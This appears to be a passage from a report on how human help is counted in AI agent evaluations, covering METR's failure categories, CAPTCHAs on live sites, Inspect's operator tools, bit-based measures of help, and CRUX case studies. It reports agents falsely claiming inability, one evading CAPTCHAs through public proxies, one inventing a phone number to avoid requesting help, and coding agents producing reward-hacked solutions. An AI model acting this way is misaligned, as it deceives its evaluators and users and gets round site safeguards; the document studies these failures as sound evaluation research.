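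Agents also hold back for reasons other than policy. METR groups ethical refusals with false claims of inability, such as an agent with a working browser saying it can't use the internet, and with "laziness", where an agent does part of a task and suggests that someone else finish. Instructions can have a similar effect. The AssistantBench benchmark includes an instruction not to guess, and in their leaderboard study Kapoor and colleagues found that some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, then withheld answers even after finding the right information. The benchmark's accuracy score is the same whether a model withholds an answer or is unable to find it.

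### METR's classification of failures

METR's 2024 guidelines sort failures by how easily more effort would fix them. A bug fix or a little training would remove a "spurious" failure on almost any task, whereas a "real" failure has no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. "Tradeoffs" fall in between, because a correction that works for one task might cause trouble on others. For example, an agent might check every step so carefully that it runs out of budget, but telling it to check less could cause mistakes elsewhere. Evaluators can either correct tradeoffs during the final test or try to fix them on practice tasks and treat any that remain as real failures.

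It can be hard to tell a bad habit from a missing ability. METR suggests three signs of a habit:

- An attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct it.
- GPT-4, with training, could identify examples accurately.
- The failure recurs, mostly in the same direction.

Training could correct a model's habit of always assuming that tasks will be easy. But a model that misjudges its budget in both directions has a calibration problem, which METR classes as a real obstacle. METR also classes difficulty using earlier information as a real obstacle, which agrees with the verdict on the lost password in the grant example.

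METR's categories and the four questions lead to different decisions about loops. METR lists repetitive behaviour as spurious and sticking too long with an unpromising strategy as a tradeoff, so its evaluators could correct either one. Under the four questions, the operator in the grant example should leave a looping agent alone. The decisions differ because METR wants to estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of extra work by its developers or users, while an assisted run tests an agent as it is now. Telling the agent that it is stuck supplies judgement that it lacks. An evaluator who breaks the loop anyway should present the result as an estimate for an improved agent.

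Evaluators also disagree about crashes. METR treats every bug as spurious, including bugs in the agent's own code. It is testing a model, which someone else could put in better software. Akkil and colleagues allow no retry after a system error or a bug in the agent. They tested Operator, OpenAI's web agent, which customers receive with its bugs included. To decide whether an operator may restart a crashed program, the evaluator therefore has to say whether that program is part of what is being tested. When the scaffold crashed during their App Store run, Kapoor and colleagues classed the crash as an infrastructure fault, which they describe as a judgement call.

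METR's safeguards mostly protect against scores that are too low. In its guidelines, METR tells researchers not to lower the total through their choice of which runs to exclude or repeat, and it treats a significantly lower score after such changes as evidence of gaming. It also lets a third party check that each failed run has an explanation and that the evaluators handled it properly. In an assisted run, the greater risk is an inflated result, because each generous decision about an obstacle helps the agent. Reviewers would therefore need to examine successes at least as closely as failures.

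### How CAPTCHAs and site changes affect web-agent results

There is good evidence that incidental obstacles are common on live websites, but much less on how far they lower scores.

Anupam and colleagues analysed 218 user comments on agents' steps in 109 tasks, and 15 of the comments (about 7%) involved CAPTCHAs or similar checks. The team then ran five models on 220 tasks that required Expedia and used one of the five, OpenAI's o4-mini, to identify the workarounds in each log, including the logs of its own runs. o4-mini tried the mobile version of the site in 59% of tasks and a cached copy from Google in 45%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched to a different travel website in 60% of tasks, compared with 5% for o4-mini.

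Kapoor and colleagues cite this study as evidence that the frequency of CAPTCHAs affects performance on web benchmarks. The inference is reasonable, but Anupam and colleagues did not compare success rates with and without CAPTCHAs, so their results don't show how large the effect is. The frequency also depends on the testers' equipment. Anupam and colleagues suggest that rotating proxies, which change the network address a website sees, could reduce it. Two teams could get different scores for the same agent on the same tasks because one team's network triggered more CAPTCHAs.

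CAPTCHAs can also distort comparisons between models. Song and colleagues tested eight models on ten types of CAPTCHA in a simulated environment. On uncluttered pages, average success ranged from 9.4% for Qwen-Max to 90% for Claude Opus 4.6, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 35.4%. Suppose that Opus and Sonnet were equally good at hotel searches and each completed 80% of them on sites without a CAPTCHA. If every site required one such puzzle first, with a single attempt, and success at the puzzle had no bearing on success at the search, their scores would be

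Opus: 0.90 × 0.80 = 72%

Sonnet: 0.354 × 0.80 = 28%

Someone who saw only these scores would conclude that Opus was far better at finding hotels. The gap could be larger or smaller on real websites, because Song and colleagues did not reproduce all the bot detection that commercial sites use.

The four questions lead to a different answer for pop-up banners. An operator shouldn't close one for the agent, because closing it is part of using a website. A person would face the same banner and close it with a click, and a deployed agent would face it too. Anupam and colleagues gave the same five models 80 tasks on the BBC's website, which reliably displayed a privacy banner. Claude 3.7 Sonnet detected the banner every time but closed it in only 7.5% of tasks. DeepSeek-R1, which could not process images, never detected it, yet reported that it had completed 54% of the tasks. However, Akkil and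 colleagues point out that such banners are mandatory in the EU, so an agent tested in Paris may need a skill it would not need in New York. They recommend testing from an American network address for consistency.

Akkil and colleagues turned some of these distinctions into benchmark rules. A person may solve certain CAPTCHAs, and the evaluator may repeat a run after a clearly external fault, such as a rate limit or a temporary outage. Bad reasoning or navigation by the agent does not justify help or a repeat run. Under these rules, Operator completed 68.6% of tasks, ranging from 100% on Apple's website to 35% on Booking.com. OpenAI had reported 87% on the original WebVoyager.

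The drop from 87% to 68.6% does not measure the effect of CAPTCHAs, because Akkil and colleagues also replaced easy tasks with harder ones, required the agent to use a named website and relied on human judges. OpenAI had also removed an unknown number of tasks before testing. If anything, letting a person solve the CAPTCHAs should have raised the score, but Akkil and colleagues do not report how often a person stepped in, so the contribution of human help to the 68.6% is unknown.

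In *WebFovea*, unreachable sites and faulty reference answers far outnumbered failures from missing skills or wrong decisions, which occurred in only about seven of 100 tasks. These counts are approximate, and some tasks fall into more than one group. Another group of six combines image CAPTCHAs with problems such as controls that the page draws as a picture, which are hard for software to identify but which a person would use without noticing anything unusual. An operator could justify solving the CAPTCHAs but should leave the controls to the agent.

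Site changes also make it harder to compare results from different years. *CAP* warns that its scores will drift as websites change their layout, content and features, and *TimeWarp* predicts that anti-bot measures will become more restrictive. An agent could therefore score lower a year later without having become worse.

### Is coping with obstacles part of competence?

The most serious objection to removing obstacles is that dealing with them is part of being competent. A travel assistant who can compare hotels only after a colleague has opened the website can't do the job alone. If the operator clears every obstacle, the result overstates what the agent can do in ordinary use, when no operator will be there to help.

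Song and colleagues make a version of this argument. They object that existing benchmarks filter out CAPTCHAs or treat them as incidental, when the important question is whether agents can take over work that websites deliberately protect from automation. Their results support this argument, because solving a CAPTCHA requires an agent to locate the right part of the page, act precisely and keep track of what has changed, and models differ greatly in how well they do this.

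Some of those skills also matter on ordinary pages. *Back to Basics* tested ten small open-weight agents on 65 mock websites and found that dragging and gestures were the weakest group of skills for all ten, with an average success rate of 12.4%. An operator who solves a slider puzzle for one of these agents hides a weakness that could also stop it from setting a price filter.

The slider example also suggests the reply that a skill the construct requires should come up again in the rest of the task. If finding the cheapest hotel requires a price filter, the agent will reach that filter after the operator has solved the CAPTCHA, and the operator must not help with it.

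Agents do sometimes have this kind of help in practice. Many people will use agents while sitting at the same computer, and they can enter a login code or solve a CAPTCHA in a few seconds. An obstacle can also disappear without any improvement in the model, for instance if a travel site decides to admit agents. Anyone who wants early warning of what would happen then needs to know what the agent can do once it is past the CAPTCHA.

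There are also obstacles that an agent should not overcome. Akkil and colleagues consider it "both unrealistic and ethically problematic" to expect agents to get past CAPTCHAs by themselves. A benchmark that records every CAPTCHA as a failure gives no credit to an agent that stops and asks for help, and rewards one that evades the check. Anupam and colleagues suggest that o4-mini gets around CAPTCHAs better than the other models because it tries more strategies, including public proxies. A user who wants an assistant to respect a website's rules would consider this a fault.

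The objection holds for claims of autonomy, which only an unassisted run can test. It also holds for lost passwords, unnoticed loops and cookie banners, since people deal with these as part of their work. But an assisted run can still measure how well an agent does the rest of a task. In the hotel example, the unassisted score was the chance of passing the CAPTCHA multiplied by the chance of finding the hotel afterwards. Solving the CAPTCHA by hand lets an evaluator estimate the second chance separately, and a benchmark like Song and colleagues' can help estimate the first.

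This separation works best when the obstacle appears once, at a clear point, and is unrelated to the agent's behavior. It fails when the agent causes the obstacle, for example by reloading a page so quickly that the website suspects a bot. An operator who keeps solving the resulting CAPTCHAs is compensating for the way the agent browses, and should count that help against the agent.

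## How operators help, and how the amount of help is measured

Evaluators who count help against an agent have to decide how heavily to weigh each intervention. An operator who restarts a crashed program and one who fills in a page of a form for the agent have each intervened once, but the second has done part of the agent's job.

### From restarting a program to doing a step

Most help takes one of seven forms. In the grant-application example they look like this, starting with the form that supplies least of the task:

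| Form of help | Example | What the agent no longer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting a crashed program | The operator restarts the virtual machine | Nothing in the application |
| Clearing a login | The operator passes on a code that the site texted to the applicant | Nothing, if the agent asked for the code |
| Repeating information already given | "The password is in your instructions" | Keep track of its materials |
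| Pointing out an error | "The site rejected the form" | Notice the problem |
| Giving a hint | "Check the format of the dates" | Find the cause |
| Choosing among the agent's options | The operator picks one of three budgets the agent has drafted | Judge which is best |
| Doing a step | The operator fills in the budget page | The whole step |

The order is only approximate, because the content of the help matters as much as its form. A hint that contains the key idea of a proof helps the agent more than a written-out line of routine algebra. The operator's choice among three budgets helps little if all three are acceptable. The amount of help is also separate from whether the help is legitimate.

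One message can also combine several forms of help. In the App Store run, the agent could not find the credentials for the Apple developer account and asked for help. A team member's reply both repeated information and hinted at a solution by suggesting that the agent reuse the credentials it already had and deal with the two-factor prompt that would follow. Kapoor and colleagues report that the agent instead searched its memory, found an access key in a hidden folder, and used it to continue without signing in. They conclude that the agent was able to authenticate and had only lost track of its materials.

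### An intervention in Inspect

An operator can use Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, to talk to an agent during a run. The institute's *Agent Intervention* describes how this works.

1. The evaluator starts the evaluation with an extra option that lets an operator connect to the running agents.
2. The operator opens a second terminal, sees a list of runs and attaches to one. The agent's messages and tool calls then appear as they happen.
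3. The operator types a message. Inspect delivers it at the start of the agent's next turn, where a turn is one response from the model plus any tool calls it makes.
4. If the message can't wait, the operator presses Escape first. This stops the model's response or the tool call in progress. Inspect marks any unfinished call as cancelled, so the model has a result for every call it made, and adds the operator's message after it.
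5. Inspect saves the message in the log as a user message whose source is "operator", and records the interruption as a separate event.

Whether an operator waits or interrupts can determine what the help achieves. If an agent is about to submit a form with the wrong grant selected, a message that arrives on the next turn may be too late.

The agent can also start the exchange. If the evaluator gives it a tool called ask_user, it can send the operator a short form, such as a text box or a list of choices. Inspect can alert the operator by email, text message or Slack, and the agent receives the answer as the result of the tool call. This lets the evaluator test whether the agent asks for help when it needs it.

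Inspect's built-in agents support all of this. For a custom agent, the developer has to make a small change to the code that runs its turns. Until then, an operator can watch the agent, cancel a tool call or end the run, but can't send it a message.

An operator also has to notice when an agent is stuck. UK AISI's *Control Channel* describes a live list of runs that shows the time since each one's last activity. In its example, one run is 8 minutes 12 seconds old and has shown no activity for 6 minutes 51 seconds. It may have stalled, but some model providers send nothing until a response is complete, so a healthy run can look idle too. The list also shows when an agent is waiting for a person, and for how long.

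From the same place, the operator can cancel one hung tool call and let the agent continue, or run a task again after an error. Cancelling the call is one of the mildest forms of help. Running the task again gives the agent another attempt, and evaluators should report it as one.

Inspect can label only the help that passes through it. If an operator clicks a security prompt on the agent's virtual machine or restarts the machine by hand, the log will contain no operator message, so someone has to write the intervention down.

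### What to record

Kapoor and colleagues recommend that evaluators record "precisely when, why, and how humans step in". A minimal record needs six fields, illustrated here with two invented entries for the grant application.

| Field | Login code | Lost password |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:32, turn 41 | 16:05, turn 88 |
| Trigger | The site requested a code from the applicant's phone | The agent had searched three folders for the password |
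| Who initiated it | The agent, by asking | The operator, after 20 minutes without progress |
| Exact content | "The code is 482913." | "The password is in the first file you read." |
| Classification | Unavoidable | Avoidable |
| Effect | The agent logged in | The agent reopened the file and logged in two turns later |

The exact content matters because a paraphrase can hide how much the operator supplied. "We reminded the agent about the password" could describe either the message in the table or one that contained the password. Recording the exact content also lets other people disagree with the classification. Kapoor and colleagues flagged their judgement call about the scaffold crash for this reason, and they found that such reasoning is rarely visible in other open-world evaluations.

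The effect is the hardest field to fill in accurately, because an evaluator can see what the agent did after the message but not what it would have done otherwise. The agent in the second entry might have opened the right file a minute later. An operator who steps in quickly will therefore record more interventions than a patient one watching the same agent.

Evaluators should also record the requests for help they refused. An agent that asks for help with every page and gets none has zero interventions, the same as an agent that never asks, even though the two behave quite differently. METR (2024) wants evaluators to finish with a report that addresses any red flags and attests that the result is valid. For an assisted run, that report should include the full list of interventions.

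### Dry runs and rules fixed in advance

A dry run is a rehearsal of the evaluation that does not count towards the result. Evaluators use it to find faults in their set-up, so that fewer faults interrupt the real run. Kapoor and colleagues did two dry runs before the App Store run and corrected several problems. Setting up the virtual machine, the logging and the accounts took them about eight hours and $50 in model costs.

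They stopped both rehearsals before submission to avoid adding test apps to Apple's review queue, so the rehearsals could not reveal obstacles in the review itself. In the real run, the agent spent ten days monitoring that review, and it resumed this monitoring after the operator's message about the credentials.

Evaluators can also help an agent after a dry run, and no tally of interventions includes this help. Suppose an agent gets stuck on the date field in a dry run, and the evaluators add a line about date formats to its instructions. If the agent then gets past the field in the real run, the tally shows no intervention, even though the agent had a hint. Evaluators should therefore publish the changes they made after each dry run, and list software repairs separately from advice about the task.

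The rehearsals are a good time to settle the rules for help. The rules should state which obstacles the operator may clear, how long to wait before stepping in, what form the help may take and when to end the run. Without them, an operator who has watched an agent for nine days may give it a more generous hint than on the first morning, and two agents with different operators will get different amounts of help. Some evaluators go further and write the hints in advance, or have a language model play the helper.

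Evaluators may also need to tell the agent the rules for human help. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that it was being evaluated, that they would judge it on avoidable human inputs, and that it could freely hand over certain obstacles such as CAPTCHAs. They worried that it would otherwise avoid asking for help even when it should.

When Apple's form requested a phone number, the agent entered one reserved for fiction instead of asking for a real one. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that their instructions may have encouraged it to minimize visible requests. One incident can't establish the cause, but there is an incentive to invent answers, because an agent that does so records fewer interventions than one that asks. A low number of interventions is therefore a good sign only if someone has also checked the log for invented answers.

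### Counting interventions, minutes and bits

The simplest measure of help is the number of interventions. It needs no special equipment, and readers understand it at once, but it gives every intervention the same weight. The App Store run had five interventions, of which the evaluators classed one as avoidable, and the number of avoidable interventions is much more informative about the agent than the total. The total also depends on how the operator groups the help, since five corrections sent in one message count as a single intervention.

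Operator time, which should include time spent watching, is a better guide to what an assisted run costs than to how much of the task the operator supplied. A person might spend half an hour recovering an account and ten seconds typing the hint that solves the problem.

Time spent helping is also different from time the agent spends waiting. A question that arrives at midnight may wait eight hours for an answer that takes a minute to write. METR's *Babysitting Evals (ACP Control Channel)* explains that on Hawk, METR's evaluation platform, an agent can pause until a person approves an action, but any time limit on the task keeps running. An agent could therefore fail because it ran out of time while its operator was asleep.

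A third approach is to measure the information in the help. If an agent has N equally likely options and the operator picks one, the operator supplies

log₂ N bits

An operator who tells an agent which of eight options to choose gives it 3 bits of information, because three yes-or-no answers, each halving the options, are enough to identify that option. An agent guessing at random would choose the same option with probability 1/8, or 2⁻³.

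If the options are not equally likely, the amount of help depends on how often the agent would have made the same choice alone. An operator who picks an option the agent would choose with probability p supplies −log₂ p bits. This is 1 bit for an option the agent would choose half the time and about 10 bits for one it would choose once in a thousand times. An option it would choose 99% of the time counts for only about 0.01 bits, which fits the intuition that telling someone to do what they were about to do anyway hardly helps.

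However, bits measure how hard the help would be to guess, not how much of the tested skill it contains. A random six-digit login code carries about 20 bits and none of the skill of writing a grant application. If the operator says which of a form's 16 fields is wrong, the message carries 4 bits and may be the whole diagnosis. Bits are therefore useful for comparing similar kinds of help, such as two choices of next step, but a total that adds the login code to the diagnosis is meaningless.

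### Expert best-of-N

In 2024, Phuong and colleagues proposed expert best-of-N, a method for estimating success rates too low to observe directly. If an agent succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, evaluators would need about 10,000 runs to expect a single success. In expert best-of-N, a person steers the agent through the task, and the method converts the bits of help they give into an estimate of how often the agent would succeed alone.

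Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, describe the procedure. At every step, the model writes N possible continuations. Software ranks them by the probability that the model assigns to each. An expert reads down the list and selects the first one that seems likely to make progress. If that is number i on the list, the expert has supplied

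log₂(i(i + 1)) bits

The formula assumes the model would choose its top-ranked continuation with probability 1/2, the second with 1/6, the third with 1/12, and so on. These probabilities add up to 1 over an infinite list. The estimated chance that the agent completes the task alone is the product of the probabilities for the continuations the expert chose.

Suppose a task has three steps, and the expert selects the first continuation, then the third, then the first. The help amounts to 1 + 3.58 + 1 = 5.58 bits. The estimated success rate is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/2 = 1/48, or about 2%.

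The method underestimates the agent's success rate when steps are easy. Even if every continuation on the list would make progress, it counts the expert's choice of the first one as 1 bit of help, which halves the estimate. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting each of ten steps right. If the expert always accepts the top continuation, the method counts 10 bits and estimates a success rate of 2⁻¹⁰, or 0.1%. The true rate is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Counting −log₂ 0.9 = 0.15 bits per step, based on the agent's real chance of success, would give the right answer, but that chance can't be worked out from the continuation's position on the list.

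Højmark and colleagues tested the method on ten short tasks with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo. They ran each task 100 times without help to find the real success rate. Then they did three expert-guided runs per task, with 16 continuations at each step. The expert method came out too low on all ten. Half of the tasks show the pattern:

| Task | Success without help | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|
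| Submit 1, then keep doubling it | 96% | 0.4% |
| Analyse a file of food sales | 95% | 5.5% |
| Calculate volumes of freon | 91% | 0.2% |
| Write scripts based on the Collatz sequence | 76% | 13.8% |
| Modify, run and modify a program | 3% | 0.8% |

The method also put the tasks in the wrong order. Its estimate for the program task, which the agent almost always failed, was four times its estimate for the freon task, which the agent almost always completed. Three guided runs per task is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain errors this large and all in the same direction. Because a success probability of zero corresponds to infinitely many bits, Højmark and colleagues left failed guided runs out of the averages, which should have raised the estimates.

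A better formula would reduce the errors, but no formula can convert the total number of bits into the correct success rate for every task. Højmark and colleagues give the example of an easy task with few bits of help and a hard task with many. Each trivial step added to the end of the easy task, such as printing "hello world", adds at least 1 bit and barely changes the chance of success. With enough of these steps, the two tasks have the same number of bits but very different success rates.

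The method can still show that a model produces the right action among its 16 continuations, even when it would seldom take that action on its own. It also works on tasks that evaluators can't easily divide into stages. But an expert may have to read many continuations at every step, which makes the method one of the most labour-intensive ways to help an agent.

### How a little help changes the success rate

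Another way to measure help is by how much it raises the chance of success. Suppose again that a task has ten independent steps and that the agent has a 90% chance of succeeding at each. Without help, a single failed step ends the run, so the agent completes the task 35% of the time.

Now suppose the operator can complete one failed step, after which the agent carries on. The run succeeds if the agent fails at most once. The chance of exactly one failure is

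10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ = 39%

so the agent now finishes 74% of the time. With two rescues available, the figure is 93%. The same calculation for a weaker agent, which succeeds at each step 70% of the time, gives much lower figures at first:

| Failed steps the operator may complete | Agent at 90% per step | Agent at 70% per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 3% |
| One | 74% | 15% |
| Two | 93% | 38% |
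| Three | 99% | 65% |

One rescue more than doubles the better agent's success rate, although the operator does at most a tenth of the steps. With three rescues, the weaker agent finishes almost twice as often as the better agent does with none. Reporting only that the weaker agent completed 65% of its runs "with some human help" would make it look like the better agent.

If the operator may complete every failed step, both agents always finish, so the success rate no longer distinguishes them. The number of interventions still does, because the better agent needs one per run on average and the weaker agent needs three. This is a good reason to publish that number even when the headline result is a success.

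A single run gives only a rough idea of that average, though. If an operator has to complete one step out of ten, the standard 95% confidence interval for the agent's failure rate per step runs from 0.3% to 44.5%. The corresponding chance of completing all ten steps alone ranges from 97.5% down to 0.3%. Even an accurate report that an agent "needed help only once" could therefore be badly misleading about how the agent would do by itself.

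Real tasks also violate the assumption that steps are independent. An agent that misunderstands the grant rules on page one may fail on pages four, six and nine for the same reason, and one early correction would prevent all three failures. The operator may also do a step better than the agent would have even if it had succeeded, which makes the later steps easier.

### What survives a failure

In the ten-step example, a failure that nobody repairs ends the run. Many agents can try again, and their chances then depend on how much of their earlier work survives the failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates the size of this effect using a model in which an agent must pass k milestones in order. The agent has B attempts in total, each at one milestone, and every attempt succeeds with probability p.

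If each failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs k successes in a row. There are about B places where such a sequence could begin, and each has probability pᵏ, so the chance of completing the task is about

B × pᵏ

If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, the k successes can fall anywhere among the B attempts. There are about Bᵏ/k! ways to place them, so the chance is about

(B × p)ᵏ / k!

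Both approximations hold when B is large and success is rare. Suppose there are four milestones, each attempt at a milestone has a one in 1,000 chance of success, and the agent gets 100 attempts. An agent that always restarts from the beginning has about one chance in 10 billion of finishing, while an agent that keeps its progress has about four chances in a million. Doubling the number of attempts doubles the restarting agent's chance and multiplies the other agent's by 16.

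The same holds for capable agents, though the effect is smaller. With a total of 12 step attempts for its ten steps, the agent that succeeds at 90% of steps finishes 42% of the time if a failure sends it back to the start. If it keeps its progress, it finishes 89% of the time, almost as often as when an operator can complete two failed steps for it.

Restarting a crashed program can help an agent more than some other interventions do. If the agent would normally lose all its work in a crash, an operator who restores that work from a saved copy may double the agent's chance of success without supplying any of the skill. The intervention record should include what the restart preserved.

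Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues developed the result for safety testing, where evaluators want to know how much a record of failures should reassure them. They applied it to a test by Phuong and colleagues in which two models each failed all ten tries at each of four milestones. For either model, forty failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 8.8% at every milestone. If failures erase all progress, evaluators can say with 97.5% confidence that the model has at most a 1% chance of completing the task in 169 attempts. If the model keeps its progress, they can say this for only 10 attempts.

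These figures depend on the strong assumptions that the agent has no other route to the goal and that it is no more likely to pass a milestone in real use than in the test. Højmark and colleagues found reason to doubt the first. When they estimated success rates by multiplying the rates for successive milestones, the real rate was outside the 97.5% confidence interval for seven of ten tasks, because agents often reached the right answer without passing every milestone in order.

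An operator can break the second assumption. The model still holds when a person guides the agent, but only if the guidance never raises the chance of passing a milestone above the rate in the test. A useful hint does raise it, so evaluators who tested an agent without hints can't use its failures to predict how it would perform with a knowledgeable helper.

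## Runs in which human interventions were reported

Few evaluators publish enough detail to measure how much they helped the agent. When Kapoor and colleagues surveyed earlier open-world evaluations, they found that almost every one lacked a clear definition of what it measured, a record of interventions, public logs, or a report of cost alongside capability. They started CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) to run open-world evaluations that include all four. Two CRUX evaluations list when a person intervened. The agent in the App Store run succeeded, but the agents that tried to write research papers failed.

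### Publishing an app

The App Store run used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold that can operate a browser and keep working for days. The agent had to build a simple app and take it through Apple's submission process. The team gave it a Mac virtual machine with administrator rights and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. They left most of OpenClaw's settings unchanged, but added a subagent (a helper agent that does part of the work) to check the main agent's output and wake it every five minutes, instead of the default 30, to look for news from Apple.

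After about eight person-hours of set-up and two dry runs, the agent took about 45 minutes in the real run to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later. The team checked on the agent once a day during the run, and the agent could ask for help at any time.

People intervened five times.

| What the person did | Why the agent needed it | Classification |
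|---|---|---|
| Approved a two-factor login prompt | Apple blocks software from clicking on sensitive prompts | Unavoidable: Apple's rule |
| Logged in to the Apple developer account | The agent had to ask the team to do it | Unavoidable: Apple's rule |
| Restarted OpenClaw | Its background process had crashed | Unavoidable: infrastructure fault |
| Approved the public release | Apple's policy and the team's own safeguard required it | Unavoidable: policy |
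| Suggested reusing the credentials | The agent had lost track of them | Avoidable |

This list is partly an inference, because the paper names only three kinds of event for the four unavoidable interventions, and the login appears only in the essay version by Kapoor and colleagues. The agent already had the account credentials, so it may have needed a person only for the two-factor step. In that case, two of the five interventions would have dealt with the same obstacle.

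Only the intervention over lost credentials counted as avoidable, because the team had already supplied them, no rule required a person to find them, and no software had failed. The agent lost them after submitting the app, while it was monitoring Apple's review. It was stuck when it asked for help, but the run might have succeeded anyway, because Apple would presumably have continued the review and the agent might have learned of the approval by email.

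The crash is harder to classify. Kapoor and colleagues judged it an infrastructure fault, which is reasonable if the evaluation is meant to measure a model's ability to get through Apple's process. But they also kept OpenClaw's default settings so that the results would reflect what a typical user could expect, and OpenClaw can crash for a typical user too. An evaluator testing OpenClaw as a product would have counted two avoidable interventions instead of one.

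The invented phone number, which the team thinks its own instructions may have encouraged, led to no intervention. Nobody noticed it until someone reviewed the logs later, and Apple approved the app anyway. Asking for a number probably would not have counted against the agent under the team's rules, because it had apparently never been given one. But an agent that tries to avoid every request, even permitted ones, would still have a reason to invent a number.

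The model costs were about $991. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and almost all the rest went to checking whether Apple had finished its review. Partway through, the agent, unprompted, handed these checks to subagents and began keeping shorter memory files, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of checks would have cost $8,400. A spammer could check far less often, so each extra app would cost closer to $25 than to $991.

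The published app works, but it has a sound switch that does nothing, and the screenshot in its App Store listing has visible formatting errors, so Apple's approval is weak evidence of quality. The agent's task included handling feedback from Apple's reviewers, but they raised no substantive objections, so the run did not test whether the agent could answer them. The team was concerned enough about automated spam to notify Apple's product security team four weeks before publishing the result.

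### Writing research papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents a task with no fixed procedure. The agents had to answer the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. For each question, an agent wrote its own paper, and the original authors graded it as if they were reviewing for a conference. The team calls this a shadow evaluation.

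One question was whether researchers can separate a language model's personality into traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was how to build an alarm that warns users when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate because the data have changed.

Both runs used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for model use, further credit for renting graphics processors, and access to several AI tools that review papers. The authors rejected both papers, giving the personality paper a 2 and the alarm paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

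Kirgis and colleagues report three interventions: a repair to the scaffold, a 24-hour extension and a request for clearer writing. Only the repair clearly meets the test for removing an incidental obstacle.

OpenClaw's software conflicted with the cryptographic signatures that Anthropic attaches to its models' reasoning, which crashed the session. The team changed the scaffold to reset the session after a crash and point the agent back to its project files. A human researcher would never face this bug, and fixing it involved none of the research. The repair also shows that intervention counts are not very informative. The automatic reset happened 14 times in the alarm run and five times in the personality run, so an operator who had restarted the agents by hand would have recorded 19 interventions instead of one.

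Each reset also erased some of the context the agent had built up. The team doubts that this affected the outcome, because one run had far more resets than the other and the papers were similarly poor. This argument is weak because there were only two runs, on different questions, and especially because the run with more resets received the lower score.

The extension is more debatable. The original deadline was 120 hours, and the team gave both agents another day because it wanted to find their best performance. Both had handed in drafts that their own AI review rated a "Weak Reject", together with a list of what they would do with more time. But they had not run out of time or money, so the extension did more than relax a somewhat arbitrary deadline. One agent had declared its project complete seven hours early, and both finished the extended runs with more than half of their model credit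 unspent. Deciding when a paper is ready is part of research, and by extending the deadline the team in effect told the agents that their papers were not ready.

The extra day made little difference. The personality agent spent nine hours testing a new method on three graphics processors, and the method failed. The alarm agent submitted a final draft that its own reviewer again rated a "Weak Reject".

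Agents get similar help on at least one benchmark, PostTrainBench, which tests whether they can improve small language models through further training. Kirgis and colleagues point out that, according to a note on its leaderboard, someone told GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before the time limit. The result shows what GPT-5.5 can do when a person keeps it working, so it isn't comparable with the score of an agent that decided for itself when to stop.

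The team's request for clearer writing was help with the task itself, because a publishable paper has to be readable and a competent author would notice that a draft wasn't. The team pointed out the problem and left the rewriting to the agents. The original authors still gave the finished papers only 1 and 2 out of 4 for clarity.

The count of three interventions also leaves out some of the help people gave. The paper separately reports that people provided credentials and set up the code repository. After two pilot runs in which the agents explored too little, the team told them to spend a minimum amount of time exploring before they started to write. This instruction is not in the count because it came before the main runs. It did not solve the problem, as the personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

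Two of the three interventions therefore did more than remove incidental obstacles. The agents still failed, which is stronger evidence of a missing ability than failure without help would be. The logs suggest that the missing ability was deciding which experiments were worth running. The agents were much better at carrying out the work, running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines that kept crashing, all without human help. The alarm agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the required kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

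The test's design may have contributed to that mistake, because it required a paper and gave the agent no option to report that it had found no answer. But a person in the same position could have started again with a new idea, and the agent had several days left to do so.

To check whether OpenClaw had caused the failure, the team repeated the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with almost 100 hours left. It did better in finding a dataset with real changes to test its ideas on, but it again ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution. The OpenClaw bug is therefore unlikely to explain the whole failure. But the result may not apply to the strongest models of the time. The team could not test Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research.

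Other reports of AI-written papers are harder to interpret because they contain less detail about the human role. Intology, a company that builds AI research systems, reported in 2025 that ACL, a leading conference on language technology, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi. In their main text, Kirgis and colleagues say that people only helped prepare the manuscript. Their table of earlier work also lists human involvement in the internal review and in the reply to the conference's reviewers. Human help with the reply matters because a good reply can persuade reviewers to accept a paper they might otherwise have rejected.

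### Training a computer

Both CRUX evaluations allowed human help in every run, so neither had an unassisted run for comparison. An experiment from March 2026 compared runs with and without help. Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators asked two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to train a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) to work as a general-purpose computer. A network that learned this could carry out computations it had never seen in training.

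According to Kapoor and colleagues, both agents failed when they worked alone, producing reward-hacked solutions that passed the test without doing what it was meant to measure. Claude Code succeeded when a person guided it, and the network it trained could carry out multi-step computations absent from the training data.

How much the person contributed to that success depends on the guidance they gave, which the survey does not describe. If they only rejected shortcuts, with messages such as "this solution stores the answers instead of computing them", then Claude Code found the working method itself. But if they chose the design of the network and the order of the training examples, and left Claude Code to write the code, the success shows that Claude Code can carry out a good plan, but not that it can devise one.

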